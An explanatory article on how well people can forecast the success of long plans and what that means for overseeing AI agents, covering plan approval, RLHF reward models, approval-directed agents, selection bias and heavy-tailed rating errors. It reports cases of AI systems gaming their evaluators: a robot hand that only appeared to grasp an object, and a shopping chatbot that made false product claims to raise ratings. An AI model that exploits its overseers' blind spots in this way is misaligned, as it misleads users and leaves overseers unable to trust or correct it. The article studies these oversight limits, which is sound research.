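# Can people judge whether a long plan will succeed, and what happens to AI systems that depend on their judgement?

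## What it means to judge a plan's chance of success

Judging a plan before anyone carries it out is a kind of forecasting, in which the judge estimates how likely a proposed sequence of actions is to reach its goal. Committees do this with building projects, and doctors with courses of treatment. In the 2020s it also became an everyday task for people who work with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit files, run commands or use websites. Many proposals for keeping such systems under human direction rely on the same estimate, either when the system is about to act or earlier, when a developer trains it on people's ratings.

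Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes its plan mode, in which the agent reads the user's files, runs commands to explore them and writes a plan. In ordinary sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. The user can accept the plan and let the agent work under automatic checks, accept it but review each edit, or send it back with comments. The agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* also drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything.

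Suppose a plan has 20 steps and moves an online shop from one payment provider to another. The user has to judge whether each step will change this shop's code as described. Step 14 may depend on the result of step 6, so the user also has to picture the half-converted program before it exists. Something may well not go as planned, and then the result depends on how the agent reacts. Even if the tests at step 20 pass, real customers' payments may fail. The user has to combine all of this into a single yes or no, and a small doubt about each step adds up to more doubt in a plan of 20 steps than in a plan of three.

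### Plans and their success probability

Research on automated planning gives these words exact meanings. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, describe a planning problem by the states the world can be in, a starting state, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a set of goal states. The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions. In a branching plan, the next action depends on how the last one turned out. The success probability of either kind is the total probability of all the paths that end in a goal state:

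$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_{\text{paths to the goal}} \; \prod_i t(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$$

Here $t(s, a, s')$ is the chance that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$.

*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) uses building a sand castle as an example. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice and then building produces a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A branching plan that allows up to three attempts at the moat, stopping once there is one, raises the probability of success to 0.46875 and requires an average of only 1.75 digs. A looping plan that repeats until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1.

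Branching helps much more when a plan includes finding something out. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013) gives the example of a robot that has to paint a widget and then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. Three widgets in ten are flawed. Without branching, the best the robot can do is assume the widget is sound, which works with probability 0.7. If it inspects the widget first and ships or rejects it based on the result, the plan succeeds with probability 0.97. It fails only when the widget is flawed and the sensor misses the flaw, which happens one time in ten (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

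The order of the steps matters a great deal. Paint removes the surface blemish that the sensor detects, so if the robot painted first, inspecting afterwards would give no useful information and the chance of success would fall back to about 0.7. Both versions contain the same actions, and a judge who overlooked this effect would be wrong by 27 percentage points. The 0.97 is slightly too high because it leaves out the paint step's 5 per cent failure rate. With a single coat, the plan works about 92 times in 100.

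Calculating a plan's exact chance of success is hard even for a judge who knows every probability. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete when the domain is described compactly. PP is a class of problems that amount to asking whether more than half of a computation's random paths end in "yes", and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. The result applies to exact answers in the worst case. Anyone with a working model of the domain can simulate the plan 10,000 times, count the successes, and usually get within about one percentage point of the true probability. The more serious obstacle for the user with the payment plan is that they have no such model.

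Success probability also ignores how good each success would be and how bad each failure would be. *Planning for Contingencies* contrasts a planner called BURIDAN, which looks for a plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold, with one called DRIPS, which maximises expected success, the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. Suppose a working payment system is worth 100 to the shop and an outage is worth −200. A plan that works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise causes an outage has an expected success of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. A cautious plan that works 70 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing scores 70, so it is the better choice even though it is less likely to succeed.

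### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's forecasts can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell plans that will succeed from plans that will fail, whatever numbers the judge attaches to them. Imagine 100 plans, of which 60 will succeed, and two judges:

| Judge | Forecast for each of the 60 plans that will succeed | Forecast for each of the 40 that will fail | Average forecast |
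| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 95% | 85% | 91% |

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge the same 100 plans, of which 60 will succeed. Ann gives every plan a 60 per cent chance, so she is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one plan from another. Ben rates every good plan above every bad one, but he gives the bad plans an 85 per cent chance and none of them succeed. Given one good plan and one bad one, Ben always picks correctly, while Ann can only guess. If the rule is to run any plan rated above 80 per cent, Ben lets all 40 failures through and Ann blocks all 60 successes.

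Ben's fault is easier to correct. Anyone who keeps a record of his forecasts can learn that a plan will fail when he gives it an 85 per cent chance, whereas a record of Ann's forecasts would not help to separate the plans that will succeed from those that will fail. Ann is still the better adviser for someone who only needs to know how many of the 100 plans will fail.

### Four routes from the judgement to the AI system

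In Claude Code's plan mode, the user approves a plan before it runs. The user has to decide whether a single plan's chances are good enough, so calibration matters. A judge who ranks plans correctly but is too optimistic about all of them will approve too many. A mistake affects one run. Some developers automate part of this work. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second AI agent, added to the company's coding agent Jules, that reviews and revises every plan that needs no human approval. It reports 9.5 per cent fewer task failures by Google's own measurement.

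A user can also choose among several candidate plans. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) studies this case with an interface called Planorama, in which people select the plan they think will help them answer a multi-step question. The researchers prepared 300 pairs of plans written by four language models. Planorama also logs whether users succeed with a plan, so the plans people prefer can be compared with the ones that actually help them. Choosing requires only discrimination, the ability to tell which plan is more likely to succeed, so optimism that raises the forecasts for both plans equally doesn't change the choice.

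People's judgements can also shape a system before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has a language model produce several answers to the same request and asks raters which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would rate an answer, and adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. When the answers are plans, the system learns partly to produce plans that raters expect to succeed. A rater's mistake can then affect thousands of later plans that the rater never sees.

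*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that reward models could let people train agents for tasks they could not do themselves. The argument assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Somebody who rates a plan before it is carried out has no outcome to evaluate. The assumption applies to that rater only if predicting the plan's result is also easier than making the plan, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

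The remaining option is for the judge to rate one proposed action at a time as a next move. This is still a forecast, because most steps are worth taking only for what they make possible later. Leike and colleagues point out that several kinds of feedback on behaviour require the user to know roughly how to do the task well. The user then has to work out which actions bring about a good result, which is called the credit assignment problem. If the user rates finished outcomes instead, the training algorithm has to solve that problem. MONA, which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), is one training method built on approval of individual actions.

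### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that would rely on a person's judgement for every action it takes. His essay is available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. It has two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

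$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{Hugh's rating of } a\,]$$

A goal-directed agent, by contrast, would choose the action that it expects to lead to the best result by its own lights.

In chess, a player who wants to win should make moves that are in fact good. Arthur instead makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, so if Hugh cannot see the point of a sacrifice, Arthur will not play it. Christiano concludes that the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's actions can be, because an action has to look good to both. If Arthur can predict exactly what Hugh will say, it does what Hugh would have told it to do, so its decisions are exactly as good as Hugh's.

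Christiano gives two reasons to build such an agent. First, it saves labour, because Arthur predicts the ratings and Hugh can oversee many agents without actually rating anything. Second, the imagined Hugh can be much stronger than the real one. He can think about each decision for longer than any real person could, and he can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. If careful thought goes into each of billions of small choices, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. The imagined Hugh's abilities can also grow in stages, with Arthur advising him or overseeing a more capable successor.

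These reasons concern what Arthur might predict about an improved Hugh, so they help only if Arthur can predict this accurately. Ratings from real people with ordinary time and knowledge give Arthur little to base that prediction on. A user who approves a coding agent's 20-step plan has few of the advantages imagined for Hugh.

Christiano did not think a weak overseer would be a disaster. If Arthur, the AI, turns out smarter than its overseer Hugh expects, he wrote, the only problem is that Arthur cannot use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans. He called this serious but fixable by trial and error. But he also allowed that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them. An agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions, and could then do worse than Hugh would have done alone. Christiano suggested making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed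 too, so that it never sets out to look for Hugh's mistakes.

Hugh's rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a needless detour and 0 to a collapse, the detour has the higher expected rating. The ratings therefore have to reflect how good the outcomes are, which again amounts to expected success. Christiano adds that Hugh should also give a lower rating to a risky crossing that happens to end well, and reward a crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe.

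### Foresight, hindsight and two kinds of error

A judge gives a foresight rating before anyone knows the outcome, and a hindsight rating after seeing what happened or a simulation of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the difference into formulas. In simplified form, let $EU(s)$ be the benefit a person can expect if the world is in state $s$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[EU(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[EU(s)]$$

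The foresight and hindsight values use the same benefit function. In the foresight value, $b$ is what the person believes about the world after interacting with the AI system. In the hindsight value, $P$ comes from a model of the world that developers can keep separate from anything the system told the person. The system can change $b$ through what it says, so it can earn a better foresight rating by making the person more hopeful.

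The same researchers measured the gap with online participants who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. In the training experiments, immediate ratings had encouraged false claims about products, so the size of this fall is weak evidence of how badly people forecast when nobody misleads them.

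Luck can distort hindsight ratings. The widget plan with a success probability of 0.97 still fails three times in a hundred, and a judge who sees only one of those failures may rate a good plan poorly. Checking someone's probability estimates therefore requires outcomes from many plans, or from many runs of the same plan. If the outcome comes from a simulation, the simulator's errors can also distort the rating.

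A rating can also go wrong because of an error about values, which is separate from forecasting. The owner of the online shop makes an error about facts if they wrongly expect the new payment system to work. If the system works as planned but the owner finds that the change was not worth having, the error is about values. Liang and colleagues assigned the requirement to their shoppers, so the shoppers' ratings fell mainly because of errors about facts. The two kinds of error are harder to separate when people set their own goals, because a low rating may reflect either. Whether people can judge a long plan is a question about facts, because they only have to judge whether the plan will reach a given goal.

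## How errors in judging plans grow and get selected

A judge who is nearly right about every step of a plan can still be badly wrong about the whole plan. Suppose each step in the 20-step plan to move an online shop to a new payment provider has a 0.95 chance of working, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the plan. The plan then has a 0.95^20 chance of working, or about 0.36. A judge who thinks each step has a 0.98 chance is off by only three percentage points per step, but will give the plan a chance of about 0.67.

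### Multiplying the steps

If each of $n$ steps works with probability $p$ and the judge believes it is $q$, the judge overstates the plan's chance by a factor of

$$\frac{q^n}{p^n} = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^n$$

If a judge puts the chance of success at each step at 0.98 when it is really 0.95, they overestimate the whole plan's chance of success by a factor of 1.2 for five steps, 1.9 for 20 and 4.7 for 50. The gap in percentage points is widest at about 30 steps, where the judge expects a 0.55 chance of success and the actual chance is 0.21. It narrows for longer plans because both figures fall towards zero.

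| Steps | Judge's estimate (0.98 per step) | True chance, no retries | True chance, one retry per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Twenty such steps all succeed with probability 0.95, so the judge who said 0.67 is now far too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. A judge who knows the true 0.95 per attempt but ignores retries would say 0.36, which is even further off.

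This calculation generously assumes that the agent notices every failure, that a failed attempt does no damage, and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the 20-step plan works with probability 0.59. So someone judging a long plan needs to know how often steps fail and how well the agent detects and repairs failures, which the plan's text may not show.

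Early tests of AI agents looked more like the case without retries. The research organisation METR times skilled people on tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and works out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

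A constant failure rate did not fit exactly. It implies that the tasks on which an agent reaches 80 per cent success are about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50 per cent, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, found they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. METR's researchers also read transcripts of failed runs and saw newer models adapting to their mistakes, where an older one had repeated actions that didn't work.

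### Steps that succeed or fail together

Independence is rarely a safe assumption, because the steps of a plan often rest on the same beliefs. Suppose the new payment provider's manual is equally likely to be accurate or out of date. With an accurate manual each step works with probability 0.99, and with an outdated one it works with probability 0.91. Any single step still has a 0.95 chance. But the 20-step plan now works with probability

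$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^{20}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.91^{20}) = 0.48$$

instead of 0.36. At 50 steps the figures are 0.31 and 0.08. Knowing that each of 20 steps has a 0.95 chance, and nothing about how they are connected, puts the plan's chance anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the steps all fail on the same occasions, and 0 if exactly one of them fails every time.

The correct rule multiplies conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones worked:

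$$\Pr(A_1, \ldots, A_n) = \Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots \Pr(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1})$$

Once ten steps have worked, the manual is probably accurate, and the remaining ten have a 0.75 chance of all working. A judge who keeps using 0.95 for each step would estimate that chance at 0.60.

The same effect makes test results hard to interpret. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has changed his view and now thinks an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Running each task several times gives more information. In the manual example, one run succeeds with probability 0.48, and two runs with the same manual both succeed with probability 0.35. If all plans were alike,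 the probability of two successes would be only 0.24. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs finds no support for a declining rate. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the analysis is evidence against a declining or constant rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Judges therefore cannot yet know whether an agent is less likely to fail in the later steps of a long task than in the early ones.

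### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned that splitting an event into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum's wiki, gives his main example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25 per cent.

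The article concedes that one surprising result can't show that 2 per cent was a bad forecast in August. But it criticises Silver for giving the candidate a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two stages, because he didn't allow for the fact that a candidate who has passed four hard tests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

Yudkowsky also says that people forget there may be more than one way to reach a stage, which is the same error as ignoring retries. He adds that they avoid extreme probabilities. If each of 20 steps has a 0.95 chance of success, the plan has a 0.36 chance, but a cautious judge who gives each step 0.8 will rate the plan at 0.01. He concludes that people should stop using the method.

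Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as a bad example. Kaufman defended the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used conditional probabilities throughout, and he saw only one plausible route to success. He pointed out that people often estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But he conceded that it is hard to imagine several earlier stages succeeding and then update as much as those successes would warrant.

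Yudkowsky and Kaufman agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether people can supply good conditional probabilities. Two contested forecasts and a remark about sales can't settle that. Kaufman's sales example is easier than most plans because a business can measure the rate at each stage from past customers, while the user with the payment plan has no such record. Multiplying probabilities can make a plan look more or less likely to succeed than it is. Laboratory studies can show in which direction people tend to misjudge compound events.

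### Choosing the highest-rated plan

When an agent generates many plans and keeps the one with the best rating, that plan's rating tends to be too high, even if the ratings are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about 2.

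The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. When the true values lie 1 apart, it is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time. When they lie 3 apart, it is 0.07, and the choice is right 98 per cent of the time. These figures are from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper showed the disappointment shrinking too fast, with a figure of 0.22 for a separation of 1.

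For plans it is more natural to let the true values vary at random too. Write $V$ for a plan's true value, $X$ for the judge's error and $U = V + X$ for the rating. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best rating among 100 plans averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. Because values and errors have the same spread, half of any high rating is, on average, error:

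$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u = \frac{u}{2}$$

So the chosen plan is worth about 1.8.

| Number of plans | Rating of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Selection still helps a great deal. A plan picked at random is worth 0 on average, and the chosen one is worth 1.8 out of a possible 2.5. A high rating is evidence of a good plan as well as of a lucky error, so considering more plans keeps raising the true value of the winner. But the chosen plan is rated 3.5, about twice its true value, which matters if the user must decide whether it is good enough to run at all.

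The remedy is to shrink each rating towards the average plan before relying on it. Here that means halving it, whether ten plans competed or 1,000. Shrinking can change the order of the plans only when some ratings are noisier than others. In that case, choosing by the uncorrected ratings favours plans that are hard to judge. For example, a long plan with a rating of 3 and an error variance of 4 has a shrunken value of 0.6, while a short plan with a rating of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has a shrunken value of 1.6, so the short plan is the better choice.

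Firms that test changes to their products have the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimated effects of the changes a firm chooses to launch are often inflated, and proposes a form of shrinkage to correct them. A firm can use its many past experiments to learn how much to shrink its estimates. Someone judging AI-written plans needs a similar record of ratings and outcomes.

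### When more choice makes things worse

The gain from selection depends on the errors having thin tails, as normal errors do, so that very large ones are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens otherwise. They consider a system that accepts any option whose rating exceeds a threshold $t$, and let $t$ rise without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails than those values, then

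$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

If rating errors are heavy-tailed, the accepted plans are no better than average, because an enormous rating is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a good plan. If the errors are independent and sufficiently thin-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the expected value of the accepted plans grows without bound as selection gets stricter.

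A success probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the theorem applies more directly to open-ended scores such as profit or predicted reward, but rare, complete misjudgements do similar damage to probabilities. Suppose the true chances of a set of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge rates them all correctly, except that each plan has a 1 per cent chance of being certain to fail while looking certain to succeed. The highest-rated of ten plans succeeds 82 per cent of the time. With 100 plans, there is at least one of these hopeless plans 63 per cent of the time, and the judge always prefers it, so the chosen plan succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Picking at random would do better, succeeding just under 50 per cent of the time. With 1,000 plans, the chosen plan almost never succeeds.

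Even when errors have thin tails, raising the threshold for accepting plans can stop helping if the size of the error depends on how good the plan is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge rates very good and very bad plans exactly and makes errors only about middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero for every true value. A rating of 10 could come from a plan that is truly worth 10, ten standard deviations above the mean, or from a middling plan with an error of about 4.5 standard deviations. The second is vastly more common, so nearly all the top-rated plans are middling. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the accepted plans' average value as the threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because middling plans worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass. With either limit, raising the threshold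 eventually brings little or no improvement.

### Bounds on the loss

Some guarantees hold whatever the pattern of errors, provided that no error is larger than some amount $e$. Let $p^*$ be the best plan and $\hat p$ the one with the highest rating. Then

$$V(\hat p) \ge U(\hat p) - e \ge U(p^*) - e \ge V(p^*) - 2e$$

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat p$ has the highest rating. The top-rated plan's chance of success is therefore at most $2e$ below the best plan's. The gap reaches $2e$ when the judge underrates the best plan by $e$ and overrates the chosen one by $e$. If every stated chance of success is within five percentage points of the truth, the user gives up at most ten points.

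Choosing one action at a time is riskier in this respect, because the loss can recur at every step. This is the position of Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, which always takes the action that its overseer would rate highest. Suppose the rating of an action is meant to equal its optimal action value, which is the total payoff from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Payoffs $t$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^t$ of their face value, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the loss when every rating is within $e$ of the optimal action value. By the argument above, the chosen action is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. The agent then arrives somewhere new and chooses again, losing at most $L$, the largest loss from any starting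 point, which counts for $\gamma L$ because it comes a step later. So

$$L \le 2e + \gamma L, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad L \le \frac{2e}{1 - \gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99, the loss can reach $200e$. If the judge instead rates the situations that actions lead to, and the immediate payoffs are known exactly, the limit is $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, or $198e$ at the same discount. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of lecture notes, says this limit is quite likely loose.

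The limit for action ratings can be reached in a simple problem. An agent chooses repeatedly between an action that gives a reward of 0.02 and one that gives nothing. With a discount of 0.99, the optimal action values are 2.00 and 1.98. The useless action is worth that much because its value is calculated as if the agent will choose well from then on. A judge who rates the first action 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high gives both 1.99. If the agent then breaks the tie the wrong way every time, it gets no reward and loses 2.00, which is 200 times the judge's error.

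For plans with a fixed number of steps and no discount, the same argument limits the loss to $2e$ per step, and Mastin and Jaillet note that other researchers have found similar bounds for such problems. If a judge's step ratings are all within one percentage point of the best achievable chance of success, relying on them could lower a 20-step plan's chance of success by up to 40 points. Relying on equally accurate ratings of whole plans would lower it by at most two points. However, equal accuracy is much harder to reach before the work starts, because someone who rates step 14 has seen what steps 1 to 13 did, while someone who rates the whole plan has not.

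Singh and Yee warn that an agent can lose very little value and still never reach its goal. Suppose the only payoff is 1 for reaching a goal 20 steps away. With a discount of 0.5, success is worth about one millionth at the start, so never reaching the goal counts as a tiny loss. With a discount of 0.99, success is worth 0.82 and the problem largely disappears, but the loss can then build up over many more steps.

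### Low average error in a learned reward model

Both limits depend on the largest error, but developers who train a reward model on people's ratings minimise the average error. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe that average as covering outputs the system produced before RLHF adjusted it. RLHF changes the system's policy, the rule by which it produces outputs, so its later outputs may be quite different.

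A short derivation connects the average error to regret, which is how much worse the trained policy is than the best one. Let $r$ be the true value of a plan and $\epsilon$ the average size of the reward model's error on the training plans. Write $C$ for the largest factor by which a policy produces any plan more often than the training data contain it. Its average error is then at most $C\epsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ maximises predicted reward and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the $2e$ argument becomes

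$$\text{regret} \le C_{\pi^*}\,\epsilon + C_{\hat\pi}\,\epsilon$$

Suppose the reward model is exactly right about every plan except one kind, which makes up one in 10,000 of the training plans. It gives those plans the highest possible rating of 1, though they are worth 0, so its average error is only 0.0001. The best plan is worth 0.9, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward produces one of the overrated plans every time. Here $C_{\hat\pi}$ is 10,000, which offsets the small average error, and the regret is 0.9. Testing the reward model on 1,000 new plans from the same source would miss the fault about nine times in ten, because the test would contain no overrated plans.

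Developers usually limit the shift by penalising the new policy for moving away from the old one. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new policy often does things that the old one hardly ever did. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. Suppose one in a billion of the old policy's plans has a rating inflated by 1,000. If the new policy produces such plans once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average predicted reward rises by about 1, while the divergence is only about 0.013. Always choosing the highest-rated of 100 plans gives a divergence of 3.6. With rarer and larger errors, the divergence can fall towards zero while the predicted reward stays just as high and the true value is no better than at the start.

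Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The ratings of tens of thousands of texts looked roughly normal in most of their tests, and a direct search for highly rated strings found only small gains at an enormous divergence. These results are mildly reassuring about small models that rate chat answers, but the researchers could observe only the ratings, not the errors, and they did not search every possible text. However, earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that true quality falls when developers optimise a policy too hard for a reward model's predictions. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on the quality of the output, as in the example with middling plans.

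Developers can also collect new ratings of the trained policy's plans and refit the reward model. This corrects the reward model's error if people can see that the plans are worthless, but reinforces it if they too expect the plans to succeed.

### Random error, shared bias and error the planner can steer

Random error has no pattern across judges or plans, and averaging reduces it. If 25 judges with independent errors rate each of the 100 plans in the normal example and their ratings are averaged, the chosen plan's true value rises from 1.8 to almost 2.5, close to the best available. Smith and Winkler's analysis and the halving of ratings both concern this kind of error.

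Averaging judges' estimates does not remove a bias they share. If 25 judges all give each step a 0.98 chance of working, they will all give the 20-step plan a 0.67 chance of success. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated. Overrating every plan equally would not change the plans' ranking, but overestimating each step can, because it favours long plans. A five-step plan whose steps each work with probability 0.85 has a 0.44 chance of success, better than the 20-step plan's 0.36. Judges who add three percentage points to every step would rank the long plan higher, at 0.67 against 0.53. Because they agree with each other, only comparing their estimates with outcomes would reveal the mistake.

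A planner can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes when its behaviour affects which mistakes the judge makes. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it appeared to be grasping it. The raters' limited view gave them a shared bias, which the policy learned to exploit through training. Results that assume the judge's errors are independent of a plan's true value guarantee nothing here. The $2e$ and $2e/(1-\gamma)$ limits still hold, even against a planner that searches for a judge's mistakes, but $e$ must then cover the worst mistake on any plan the planner could produce. If a judge's stated chance of success can be wrong by 0.5 on even one such plan, the $2e$ limit is 1 and guarantees nothing.

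## Arguments about whether people can assess a stronger planner's plan

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether a judge can avoid such large errors when the planner is more capable than the judge. They have argued mostly from thought experiments and everyday comparisons. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think people cannot check the plans that matter most. Paul Christiano thinks people often could, with help from other AI systems.

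### Plans that could change the world

Soares asks what could make someone at least 50 per cent confident, before launching a very capable AI system, that it will end the period in which AI could destroy humanity. MIRI's researchers call an action that achieves this a pivotal act. One possible answer is that people have read the system's plan and believe it will work. If that belief were well founded, the system's motives would not matter. Soares thinks it can't be, for these reasons:

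1. A plan for a pivotal act would rely on technology that people do not understand well enough to predict what it will do.
2. Such a plan would also leave many decisions for later, because they depend on results the planner does not have yet.
3. Approving the plan therefore means trusting the planner to make those decisions well.

He concludes that reading a plan cannot replace knowing what the planner is trying to do. His example of the problem with technology is a long string of commands that turns out to describe DNA, which supposedly codes for a protein factory, which can supposedly build a general-purpose nanofactory. A judge could hardly confirm that the commands do this and nothing else. He also writes that a real plan is "less like a story and more like a tree", and illustrates the problem with later decisions by imagining a plan to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about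 the results and carry on until the machines work.

The robot's plan to inspect a widget and then ship or reject it is also a tree, but all its branches are written out, so a judge can evaluate it without trusting the robot. In Soares's laboratory plan, the words "think about the results" stand for branches that nobody has written. Writing them all out would not help much, because even two possible results at each of 20 decision points produce about a million paths.

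The obvious reply is to approve the plan in stages. The judge approves the laboratory, looks at the first results and then decides about the next experiment. This works as long as each stage is harmless and the judge can understand its results. It does not help with the DNA, where the dangerous step comes before anyone understands the result. One reader of Soares's argument suggested accepting only the kinds of plan that people are hard to fool about, and guessed that some pivotal acts would qualify, but warned that other plans would only seem easy to check. People therefore need a reliable way to tell which plans they can judge.

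Soares also assumes that an early system could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If AI improves gradually instead, no single plan has to achieve so much, and people can learn from a record of smaller plans. Soares admitted that he had trouble picturing how that would go.

In the MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that a plan people could not have made themselves works because the AI knows something they don't, so they cannot work out everything the plan will do. He concludes that no AI output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. For example, people in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they had not discovered.

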